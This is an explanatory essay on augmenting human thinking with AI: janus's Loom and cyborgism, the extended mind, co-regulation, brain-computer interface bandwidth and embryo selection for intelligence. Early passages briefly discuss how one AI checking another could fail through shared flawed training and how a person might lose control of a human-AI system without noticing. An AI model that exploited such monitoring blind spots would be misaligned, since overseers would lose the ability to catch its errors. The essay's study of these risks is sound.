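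Some of a language model's flaws are useful to a person thinking with it. A small change to the text can greatly change the output, so the person can easily redirect it. The model starts each problem afresh, whereas people get stuck in a line of thought, and it will reason from premises that no sensible person holds. Uneven output can also help a researcher who keeps only the best answers, though a company selling a chatbot needs even the worst to be acceptable. If one continuation in twenty contains a good idea, twenty independent tries have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. This works only if the researcher can recognise a good idea.

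Companies usually train a base model further to make it helpful and well behaved. NicholasKees and janus thought this training narrowed what a person could get out of the model and made it more goal-directed, and janus worked almost entirely with base models.

### One session

Janus built a program called Loom for working this way. It stores text as a tree. The user can ask for several continuations from any point, read them side by side and return to any earlier fork.

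Suppose a researcher wants to know how a plan to have one AI check another's work might fail. Asking a base model directly works badly, because an answer is only one of many things that might follow a question. The researcher instead writes the opening of a document that would contain the answer, perhaps an engineer's account, dated two years from now, of why the plan had to be abandoned. The opening stops mid-sentence at "The first sign of trouble was".

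The model produces eight continuations, each a paragraph long. Several are nonsense, and in two the cause is a lack of money. In another, the two AIs have learned from the same flawed examples, so the checker misses the errors that the first AI makes. The researcher picks that one, deletes its last two sentences, which are about a lawsuit, and types "We could have caught this if". The model then produces eight more continuations from there. An hour later the researcher returns to the first eight, continues from one of the two about money, finds a point there about who pays the checkers, and joins the two ideas by hand.

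The scene is invented, but janus describes the same moves. Janus generated from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations at a time, and usually branched again within a paragraph. Janus steered mostly by choosing among the continuations, and the edits were often half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree of continuations was about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300.

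*Multiversal views on language models* (2021), a paper on branching interfaces, advises against branching after a fixed number of tokens. In the middle of a set phrase, the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, and forcing an alternative there produces incoherent text. Branches are more likely to be both different and sensible where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. The paper also warns that if an interface makes generating easy and editing hard, people drift into passively accepting whatever the model gives them.

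In the researcher's session, the model supplies the variety, and the researcher decides what the document is for and which paragraphs to keep. In Ashby's measure of selection, choosing one continuation out of eight counts as three bits, and ten such choices in a row pick out one of about a billion (8¹⁰) possible paths. A person can therefore have a large influence on a text while writing very little of it.

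An agent with the same assignment might return a report on five ways the plan could fail. The researcher would still set the goal and judge the result, but the agent would make every choice in between, including which possible failures to investigate and which to drop. If it dropped the shared flaw in the training examples early, the report would probably not mention it, and a reader would have no reason to think of it. This matters less when results are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests, and delegation then saves a lot of time.

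### Who is steering?

NicholasKees and janus claimed that in such a system only the human steers. A commenter on the post replied that this "captures an important truth" but is false without qualification, because the model also affects where the text goes. Janus's own account supports the commenter. In 2020, janus was using GPT-3 through a text-adventure game when a character described a "Loom of Time" for weaving together branching futures. Janus steered the story towards finding out more, and one branch produced an operating manual. It described the tool janus had been wanting, which janus soon built. Janus had wanted roughly that kind of revelation but had not chosen or expected a manual. Janus also reports nearly always expecting the purpose of a piece of work to change during the process.

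The person can reject any option at each branch, but the model writes the options. If all eight are biased in the same direction, someone who only picks the best one each time can still end up somewhere they didn't intend. The main protection is for the person to write new text as well as choose among the model's options, so the warning about passive interfaces matters more than it first appears.

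Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Someone suggested in reply that losing control would look less like a struggle between person and machine than like a new set of goals that neither had before. NicholasKees and janus had already listed the lack of a formal account of agency as a significant risk, because researchers might not notice if they built a system whose goals no longer came from the human.

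### How the plan could fail

The most basic risk for cyborgism was that it would not work. NicholasKees and janus admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. Janus had used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months and wrote that it had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The benefits were mostly indirect and came from learning how such models behave. By 2020, janus had noticed that they do better when they write out their reasoning, about two years before this was widely recognised. This was a real gain in understanding, but someone could also make it by studying models closely without thinking in partnership with them.

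People following the plan could also end up building agents after all. NicholasKees and janus compare this to designing a missile. Its designers can improve the shape and the sights, but they can't predict the wind, so they eventually install a computer that steers the missile towards the target. The machine becomes more useful each time they hand it a little more of the goal-seeking. Similarly, a record of everything a person chose in Loom would be excellent data for training a model to make the choices, and people would always be tempted to use it.

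NicholasKees and janus worried most that any method that helps alignment researchers think would also help people who make AI more capable. They considered avoiding public demonstrations, keeping tools awkward to use, restricting access and, if necessary, abandoning the work. But they expected that the better a tool worked, the harder it would be to contain. Cyborgism can improve safety only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up work on capabilities, and they had no method that was useful for alignment alone.

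One commenter raised a different objection, that the person becomes the bottleneck. A hundred people can mix a cake very quickly, but it still takes half an hour to bake. The commenter argued that agents will outpace any process that has to wait for human judgement, and would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50 per cent. Someone replied that full AI agency would eventually win, but that it "isn't set in stone" how far human-steered AI could go first. In the session above, the researcher's time goes into reading eight paragraphs for every one kept.

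### After agents arrived

Developers went on to make most of the repairs that NicholasKees and janus had warned against. *Symbiotic AI* (Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting change in how people use computers. To send an email, a person used to open a program, write the message, enter an address and press a button. Now the person can state the goal and leave the steps to an agent. Bovo and colleagues want users to remain in charge, but they mostly offer questions, such as how many agents one person can supervise and how to keep control of the steps without losing the benefit of delegating them. In cyborgism, the person keeps control by giving up much of that benefit.

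The programme stayed small. Loom had an open-source version, which janus soon called old and difficult to use, but the newer versions were private. In July 2024, NicholasKees and Vanhanen released an experimental tool, presented in *Pantheon Interface* (2024), in which the AI prompts the user to think. The user types out a stream of thoughts, one at a time, and AI characters called daemons read along and interrupt with questions and comments. This avoids the menu problem because the main text remains the user's own, though a well-timed question can still steer the user's thinking. Vanhanen has since co-founded a company, Mosaic Labs, and still works on new interfaces for language models.

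LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page is still a stub that lists later posts on interfaces and on the risks of bringing language models into human thinking. This is weak evidence that the idea survived more as an interest in better tools than as a strategy for the world. The strategy had depended on people choosing not to build agents, but AI companies decided to build them.

### When does a tool become part of a mind?

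NicholasKees and janus hoped that, in the longer term, models would be so well integrated with people that they would be extensions of their minds. Clark and Chalmers had already argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some thinking takes place outside the head. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that everyone would call the turning thinking if an implant did it inside the skull, and they saw no reason to treat the button differently. Their general principle is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

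Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

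Four features of Otto's case support this. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth as debatable. They thought in 1998 that the internet would probably lack several of these features unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

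Clark wrote about the subject again in a May 2025 article for *Nature Communications*. According to *Extending minds with generative AI*, a podcast episode about the article, Clark places AI in a long history of people thinking with outside aids and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene". This is roughly the habit of choosing carefully which aids to think with and when to trust them. Otto, who trusts his notebook automatically, needs little of this care because he wrote the notebook himself.

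### Do today's assistants qualify?

Someone who often uses a chatbot on their phone can meet the first two conditions about as well as Otto does. The third depends on the user, and many people accept what an assistant writes without checking it. Assistants usually fail the fourth. The answer to a new question doesn't exist until the model generates it, so the user cannot have endorsed it earlier, and it would be odd to say they already believed it. The same question may also get a different answer tomorrow. An assistant that stores and retrieves notes the user has read and approved comes much closer to Otto's notebook.

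The Tetris argument's standard is easier to meet because it concerns processes rather than stored beliefs. In a Loom session, as in Tetris, the person and the program each react to the other's last move, and the person would think differently without the exchange. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar exchange in education, in which a student sets the goal and writes the prompt, and the AI's response may lead the student to reframe the problem. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for creative work that lies between what a person directs entirely from within and what takes in outside processes. The term seems to fit a Loom paragraph that a person has chosen, trimmed and partly written.

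The third condition, automatic endorsement, is the problem for safety because it makes mistakes hard to notice, as Musk's merge would. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street, and who believes it and walks to the wrong street.

Loom makes people less likely to endorse a model's text automatically. Janus noted in the comments that seeing many continuations at once reduced the emotional effect of any one of them, because it showed how arbitrary each was. Another commenter, who had used a similar method, described the opposite experience, with "no barrier" between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned others about hurtful output and lost sleep. A person can work closely with a model in either way, but is in a good position to disagree with it only when they keep the kind of distance Janus described.

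### Co-regulation

In the position paper *AI as Part of Self* (May 2026), Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou draw a stronger conclusion from the extended mind. They argue that people cannot make AI safe by constraining it from outside, because it already takes part in the thinking of the people constraining it. For example, a news feed selects what someone sees before they start to think about it. They borrow the name "System 0" for this kind of influence, by analogy with psychologists' System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation). They want researchers to align the person and the AI as one system.

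Such a system should work through what they call cognitive co-regulation, a process in which a person and an AI continually shape each other's thinking and neither fully controls the beliefs that result. For example, a doctor might read scans with an AI that adjusts how readily it warns when the doctor dismisses some of its warnings. The doctor, in turn, learns from the remaining warnings to look twice at a kind of shadow that used to seem harmless. People would still set the goals, make the moral judgements and interpret the context, while the AI would find patterns, combine information and explore what might have happened otherwise. To keep users from simply deferring to it, the AI should reveal its sources where it can, signal its uncertainty, make sources easy to compare and prompt users to check when the stakes are high.

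These features are sensible, but engineers have to build them and companies have to keep them, so they are still constraints from outside. Co-regulation also conflicts with cyborgism on the central question of who is in control. NicholasKees and janus wanted only the human to steer, whereas Gutoreva and colleagues accept that neither party fully controls the outcome. The second view is probably a more accurate description of what happens when people use AI, but that doesn't show that sharing control is safe.

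Current assistants meet the descriptive half of the definition, because users adjust to them and an assistant that remembers its users adjusts in return. It is much less certain that the two also restrain each other. An assistant that combines many sources into one fluent answer gives its user little to compare, and Gutoreva and colleagues themselves warn that people come to treat such systems as oracles.

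They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and they suggest ways to measure the coupling between a person and an AI. One is the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much knowing one's decisions reduces uncertainty about the other's. But mutual information is symmetric, so it can be the same whether the person copies the AI or the AI copies the person. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would detect copying, but a person who disagreed at random would also appear independent.

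Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that the older model of human supervision fails when agents work through long tasks, which is one of their main reasons for wanting co-regulation. But a user has nothing to regulate while an agent works alone overnight, and they concede that their claims, which they developed mainly with conversational models in mind, may not apply to agents that work for long periods.

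## How much can brain-computer interfaces widen the link between brain and machine?

A person in a Loom session communicates with the model only through a screen and keyboard. Musk wanted brain implants because he thought this kind of link was too slow for a person and an AI to work as one mind. Paralysed people have since used implants to type, speak and move a cursor with brain signals alone, which provides some evidence to check his argument against.

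### From brain activity to a moving cursor

In an interface that reads the brain, a sensor picks up a physical trace of neural activity, and electronics turn it into a clean digital signal. A program called a decoder then uses the signal to estimate what the person is trying to do, and a cursor, synthetic voice or robotic arm carries out that action.

Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Musk's company. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes lie against his neurons and detect their spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. His motor cortex still becomes active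 when he tries to move, although his body doesn't respond.

The decoder has to be fitted to each user. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when the user is at rest, 35 times when the user tries to move right and 5 times when the user tries to move left. A reading of 35 then suggests "right". One neuron is unreliable because it also fires for other reasons, so the decoder combines many. During calibration, the user tries to follow a target on the screen, and the program finds the weights that best convert all the firing rates into the movement needed to follow it. The program then applies those weights when the user chooses where the cursor should go. A speech decoder does much the same with speech sounds or words, usually with a language model to choose the most likely sentence.

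Neuralink has had more than 30 participants. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start LINK, which it called the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and that the announcement didn't give the number of participants or an end date. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, may be eligible. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists active studies of device control and speech for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment.

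Recent progress has been most striking in speech. In September 2026 the implant maker Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used its device to speak in real time. She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant in Neuralink's speech trial turned a patient's imagined speech into sound, in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

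### Electrodes, ultrasound and recording from outside the head

Electrodes in the cortex detect single spikes as they happen, but only from the neurons nearest to them. Even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, according to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a start-up developing an alternative. Electrodes also require brain surgery, which risks bleeding and infection. Few healthy people would volunteer, so researchers have recordings from relatively few brains.

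Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields just outside the head. Both cover much of the brain and track changes within milliseconds, without surgery. But each sensor blends signals from a huge number of neurons. Aleph argues that even millions of sensors would not improve the resolution, because the blurring comes from the way the fields spread.

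Functional ultrasound has fine spatial resolution but a slow signal. Active neurons draw in more blood, and sound waves that scatter off red blood cells show where it goes. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre. The scanner produces a new frame every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood responds one to two seconds after the neurons do, long enough for someone talking at a comfortable pace to say about three to five words. Zhang also considers the safety of long-term exposure to ultrasound unclear.

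The other difficulty is that ultrasound doesn't pass easily through the skull. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) describes how researchers have made functional ultrasound work during brain operations and in a patient whose reconstructed skull included a piece that lets sound through. In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed through-skull ultrasound image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain. Its researchers infused tiny gas bubbles into the blood for four minutes. Ultrasound normally blurs together objects closer than about one wavelength, but when the bubbles are sparse enough not to overlap, software can locate the centre of each one much more precisely. Millions of these positions together form a map of the vessels.

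The map is an advance in imaging, but it shows anatomy and blood flow, and nobody decoded thoughts from it. Aleph aims to track brain activity without bubbles. That will be harder because red blood cells scatter much less sound, and the technique that produced the map's finest detail works only with bubbles.

Investors are nevertheless funding ultrasound interfaces. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, raised $252 million in its first round in January 2026, according to Bloomberg, or $250 million, according to TechCrunch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes the company's plan to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", to send and receive information by ultrasound and similar means, and to avoid implants in brain tissue. Mineault mentions that molecules could help through gene therapy that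 lets ultrasound detect neural activity directly, without waiting for changes in blood flow. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". A smaller company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. Merge's announcements describe its aims and do not yet report a working interface.

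### How much information a selection carries

Engineers often compare interfaces by the information in one selection, such as one letter. The standard formula is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

where B is the number of bits per selection, N is the number of options and P is the probability that the interface picks the one the user meant. A perfect interface delivers log₂ N bits. The other two terms are negative, and they subtract the uncertainty that errors leave behind. The second covers the doubt about whether a given selection is right, and the third also allows for not knowing which of the N − 1 other options the user wanted if it is wrong.

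With 26 letters and 95 per cent accuracy, the first term is log₂ 26, or 4.70, the second is 0.95 × log₂ 0.95, or −0.07, and the third is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/25), or −0.45. They add up to about 4.2 bits per letter, so a user who selects one letter a second sends about 4.2 bits a second. At 71 per cent accuracy, a letter carries about 2.5 bits.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* analyses an older kind of interface, in which symbols flash on a grid and EEG detects the brain's response when the one the user wants lights up. With 36 symbols, an error-free selection carries 5.17 bits, but it takes at least 1.5 seconds and more realistically 3, so the user can send at most 1.7 to 3.4 bits a second.

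The formula treats all letters as equally likely, so it overstates how much information text carries. An "e" after "th", for example, adds little because it is easy to predict. On average, an English letter carries only about one bit given the preceding text. A handwriting implant from 2021 reached 90 characters a minute. At 95 per cent accuracy, that is about 6.3 bits a second by the formula, but only 1.5 if each character counts as one bit. Both figures are correct, but a company could make its device look four times faster than an equally fast rival by using the first method for its own device and the second for the rival's.

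Counting every channel at one bit per character and five characters per word gives a fairer comparison:

| Channel | Speed | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 bits a second |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5 bits a second |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 bits a second |
| Comfortable narration | 160 words a minute | 13 bits a second |

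The speeds come from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Most people type far more slowly than an expert. *Silent speech with ultrasound* (Casecnikovs, Abdullin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that speech is roughly four times as fast as ordinary typing, which would put an ordinary typist at about 40 words a minute. The 2023 implant was already faster than that, but still much slower than talking, which a healthy person can do without an operation. Musk's comparison with two thumbs on a phone makes the existing link look narrower than it is.

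### Reading text from outside the skull

The best recent results without surgery come from people who are typing. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which Meta trained on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, each of whom typed for ten hours in an MEG machine. It gets 61 per cent of words right, and 78 per cent for the best participant, compared with 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. Dolan's *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (2026) covers a separate study by Meta's researchers in *Nature Neuroscience*, in which volunteers typed sentences they had memorised and the decoder got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average.

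Some of the accuracy comes from a language model that turns uncertain letters into plausible sentences, so the accuracy alone doesn't show how much the system relies on the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tests one possible shortcut, inferring the letters from keystroke timing alone. Brain2Qwerty does use the brain recordings, because its accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent when researchers replaced them with artificial signals with the same timing. Chance is 3.45 per cent on this measure, which gives rare letters as much weight as common ones.

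The system, though, reads the brain activity of people whose fingers are moving. According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), a paper that sets out a contest for decoding words from MEG, there is no clear path from there to patients who can't move their fingers. For healthy people, the system recovers about six in ten words of a text that the keyboard has already recorded perfectly. Decoding speech without surgery is further behind. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones reported the first result that clearly beat chance on standard measures only in 2025, in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*.

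Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, wants to turn thought directly into text. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that the company recorded roughly 10,000 hours of non-invasive brain data from thousands of people in six months. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), a researcher who had just joined Conduit wrote that its models' cosine similarity score rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. The models turn brain activity into a list of numbers that represents a meaning, and the score is 1 when this list points in the same direction as the list for what the person wrote.

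A logarithmic law means that every tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. Going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and the next equal improvement requires 100,000 hours. At 10,000 hours every six months, Conduit would need another four and a half years to reach that total, though it could speed up. Bashkansky's claim gives the shape of the curve but not its height or steepness, so decoding could be approaching usefulness or improving only slightly from a very poor level.

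The best published support for Conduit's curve comes from Meta, which also found that accuracy improved with the logarithm of the amount of data. But Meta measured words that people were typing, over about 90 hours in total, while Conduit hopes to decode meaning before anyone has typed it. Conduit also spreads its recordings over thousands of people. Models often do better when trained on many hours from one person than on the same number of hours from many people, so Conduit's hours and Meta's may not be equally useful for training.

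### Writing is much less developed

Musk's third layer would also have to write the AI's answers into the brain. Devices write to the brain by stimulating neurons, usually with electrical pulses, and this already has medical uses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites implants that respond to brain activity in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and a robotic arm that its user controlled better when stimulation supplied a sense of touch. These devices disrupt a harmful rhythm or produce a sensation, which is far simpler than putting a sentence into somebody's mind.

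Vision is the most ambitious use that companies are close to testing. Neuralink lists a trial for people with severe vision impairment as upcoming, and has put a visual implant in a blind cat. But Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, all the patients remained legally blind and the main companies had left the business. Ultrasound can stimulate the brain as well as image it, but Zhang describes systems that do both in a closed loop as proofs of concept. Even in Bashkansky's optimistic scenario, Conduit is still improving how it reads the brain in 2030 and is only starting on general writing to it.

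One reason for the gap is that a reading device can succeed with a small, partial sample of brain activity that correlates with what the person wants, while a writing device has to cause the right activity, which differs from one brain to another. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's skill, for example, would require a pattern that matches the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which develop together through practice. Jiang doubts that stimulation could replace this practice, though it may speed it up. Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write facts or abstract concepts directly into the brain.

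It's also not obvious that a healthy person needs a wider channel into the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, but someone reading English takes in between 28 and 45 bits a second.

### Ten bits a second

These figures lead to the strongest argument against Musk's plan. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that people act, perceive and remember at about ten bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke doesn't. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second at about one bit each, or about ten bits a second.

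Musk could answer that this measures the fingers, which he wants to bypass. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks that aren't limited by movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so each one carries about 65 bits of information. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft act at about 10 bits a second.

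If people take in information as slowly as they put it out, a faster output will not help much. Zheng and Meister think it is an illusion that our inner life is much richer than what we can express, and they call this the "Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things (2¹⁰) in the next second, and may feel able to do all of them, but does them one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Musk communicate at about ten bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

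Ten bits a second is a round number, and their table includes higher ones. Besides the figure for reading, it lists 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure depends partly on what one counts; *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing human speech with animal communication, cites about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech but about 13 for the words. All these rates are far below the millions or billions of bits a second that people associate with broadband.

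### The replies

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report a published comment in which the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit of ten bits a second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. Staying upright after tripping, for example, takes many rapid adjustments that nobody decides on. This is a good objection to calling ten bits a second the speed of a whole human being, but it doesn't weaken the case against Musk, because he wanted faster thought. Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, that the argument for the limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

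Paradromics, which promotes high-data-rate implants and has an interest in the answer, published a reply, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. The reply divides the body into 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each and takes 10 snapshots a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. This is a calculated upper limit because it treats every posture as equally likely at every moment. An elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most snapshots carry much less information than the calculation assumes.

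Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, and that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words. In its better argument, Paradromics replies that reading about the Grand Canyon isn't the same as seeing it, and that people want to act for themselves as well as get the task done. I think this is right, and it's a strong reason to build implants with many channels for people who have lost sight or movement, but it doesn't show that the same channels would make anyone think faster.

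Jiang agrees with much of Zheng and Meister's argument but explains why more electrodes can still be worthwhile. Jiang separates the raw capacity of the interface, the brain states that software can distinguish, and what the person can confirm and express. A device may need to record a vast amount of noisy activity to recover a few reliable bits, so extra electrodes can reduce errors and make an interface more pleasant to use even after they stop speeding up the user's decisions. Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist. Experiments would be needed to measure its size if it does.

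### Is bandwidth the limit on coupling?

For many paralysed people it is. Someone who can't speak or move has thoughts they want to express and almost no way to do so, and five bits a second is enough for a conversation. Even people who can talk may gain a lot from an implant. Arbaugh used to work a screen with a stick in his mouth, and Neuralink's website quotes him as saying "Through Neuralink, I found work." The company chose the quotation, but it is believable.

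A healthy person working with an AI spends most of the time on things other than entering input. In the Loom session, the researcher chose one of eight paragraphs. If each paragraph has 100 words and the researcher reads 238 words a minute, an average speed for non-fiction, reading all eight takes about three minutes and twenty seconds. Clicking on the best one takes about a second. A perfect implant would save that second, but it would not shorten the reading or improve the choice.

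An implant could also pick up signals that the user never decides to send, which seems to me the best remaining argument for a wider channel. In Bashkansky's scenario for 2027, a researcher wearing a headband glances at a plot and feels confused by the labels. Conduit's model turns the confusion into a polite instruction to relabel the legend, and an AI agent carries it out. Because such signals don't depend on a deliberate choice, the limit of ten bits a second may not apply to them in the same way. An AI could use them to detect that a user had stopped following a proof, and explain the step again before the user asked.

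Brain-computer interfaces would also make it less clear who gave an instruction. The decoder has to fill in whatever a vague feeling leaves out, and in the scenario it sends the result automatically every ten seconds. Later, the researcher briefly thinks about the next day's lunch while making coffee, and the agent starts preparing material for it. Jiang answers that a decoded state counts as something a person has said only when that person selects and confirms it. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it, or is trying not to say it. Checking returns the user to the slow part of the process, but skipping the check makes the AI respond more directly to brain activity, even when that activity doesn't reflect what the person has decided.

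Some of the convenience of a brain-computer interface doesn't require reading the brain. Casecnikovs and colleagues at Aleph put an ultrasound probe under the chin and trained a model to recognise silently mouthed speech from tongue movements. With only 50 hours of training data, the model got 15.6 per cent of words wrong. This approach would give users something close to the speed and privacy that people hope for from telepathy, and because users have to mouth the words, it would also be clear that they meant to say them.

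To show that an interface raises a healthy person's intelligence, a study would have to find that people who use an AI through the interface solve harder problems than people who use the same AI by voice and screen. The trials on Neuralink's list are designed to restore movement, speech and sight. They can establish whether the implants are safe and useful for patients, but not whether they make healthy people more intelligent, because a patient who learns to type faster with an implant is recovering an ability that most people already have.

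## Could people be made much more intelligent before autonomous AGI arrives?

Biological enhancement would change the brain itself, usually through the genes that shape its development, rather than give it a faster link to a machine. The best-known advocates of enhancement see it as part of a larger plan in which governments would stop AGI development, scientists would use the time to make some people far more intelligent, and those people would solve the alignment problem.

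### Stop first, then enhance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give their version in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that people today can't reliably tell a solution from something that only looks like one. They compare AI researchers with alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone. They also reject handing the problem to an AI, because one capable of solving it would be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

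They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They call enhancement the most promising of several options but admit that it may not work. They are much firmer that it is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and would lose a race against companies building AI as fast as they could.

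In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human enhancement, sets a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On IQ tests it is 15 points, so the target is an IQ of 205, which is 105 points above average. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, so chance would produce around eight such people in today's population. About one in a trillion is seven above, so there is probably nobody alive at that level. No test can measure an IQ of 205 because there is nobody to calibrate it on, so the number indicates how rare such ability would be.

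Benson-Tilsen thinks smaller gains would not be enough because AGI raises philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. He wants lead poisoning eliminated, which would make many people more intelligent, but this would barely raise the maximum level of intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, he considers another reason, which is that a modest gain spread over many people might speed up dangerous work on AI capabilities more than work on alignment. Many moderately clever people can work on capabilities in parallel, but alignment researchers have to understand most of the known constraints before they can look for solutions in useful places.

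The case for such an extreme target depends on the claim that alignment has a threshold of this kind. If alignment consists mostly of hard but ordinary research problems, ten thousand more people as capable as today's best researchers would help a great deal.

### The best of ten embryos

Parents can already buy one form of genetic enhancement, embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can then read DNA from a few cells of each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the best score. The American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

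The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is

gain = i(n) × r × s

where i(n) is the expected top score among n random draws, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. If r is 0.3 and s is 12 points, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 12, or about 5.5 points, compared with the target of 105.

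The formula uses siblings because a couple's embryos are siblings. Among strangers, a score may predict IQ partly because it reflects differences in upbringing, which don't distinguish one embryo from another. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that genetic effects on cognitive traits often look substantially smaller within families than between them.

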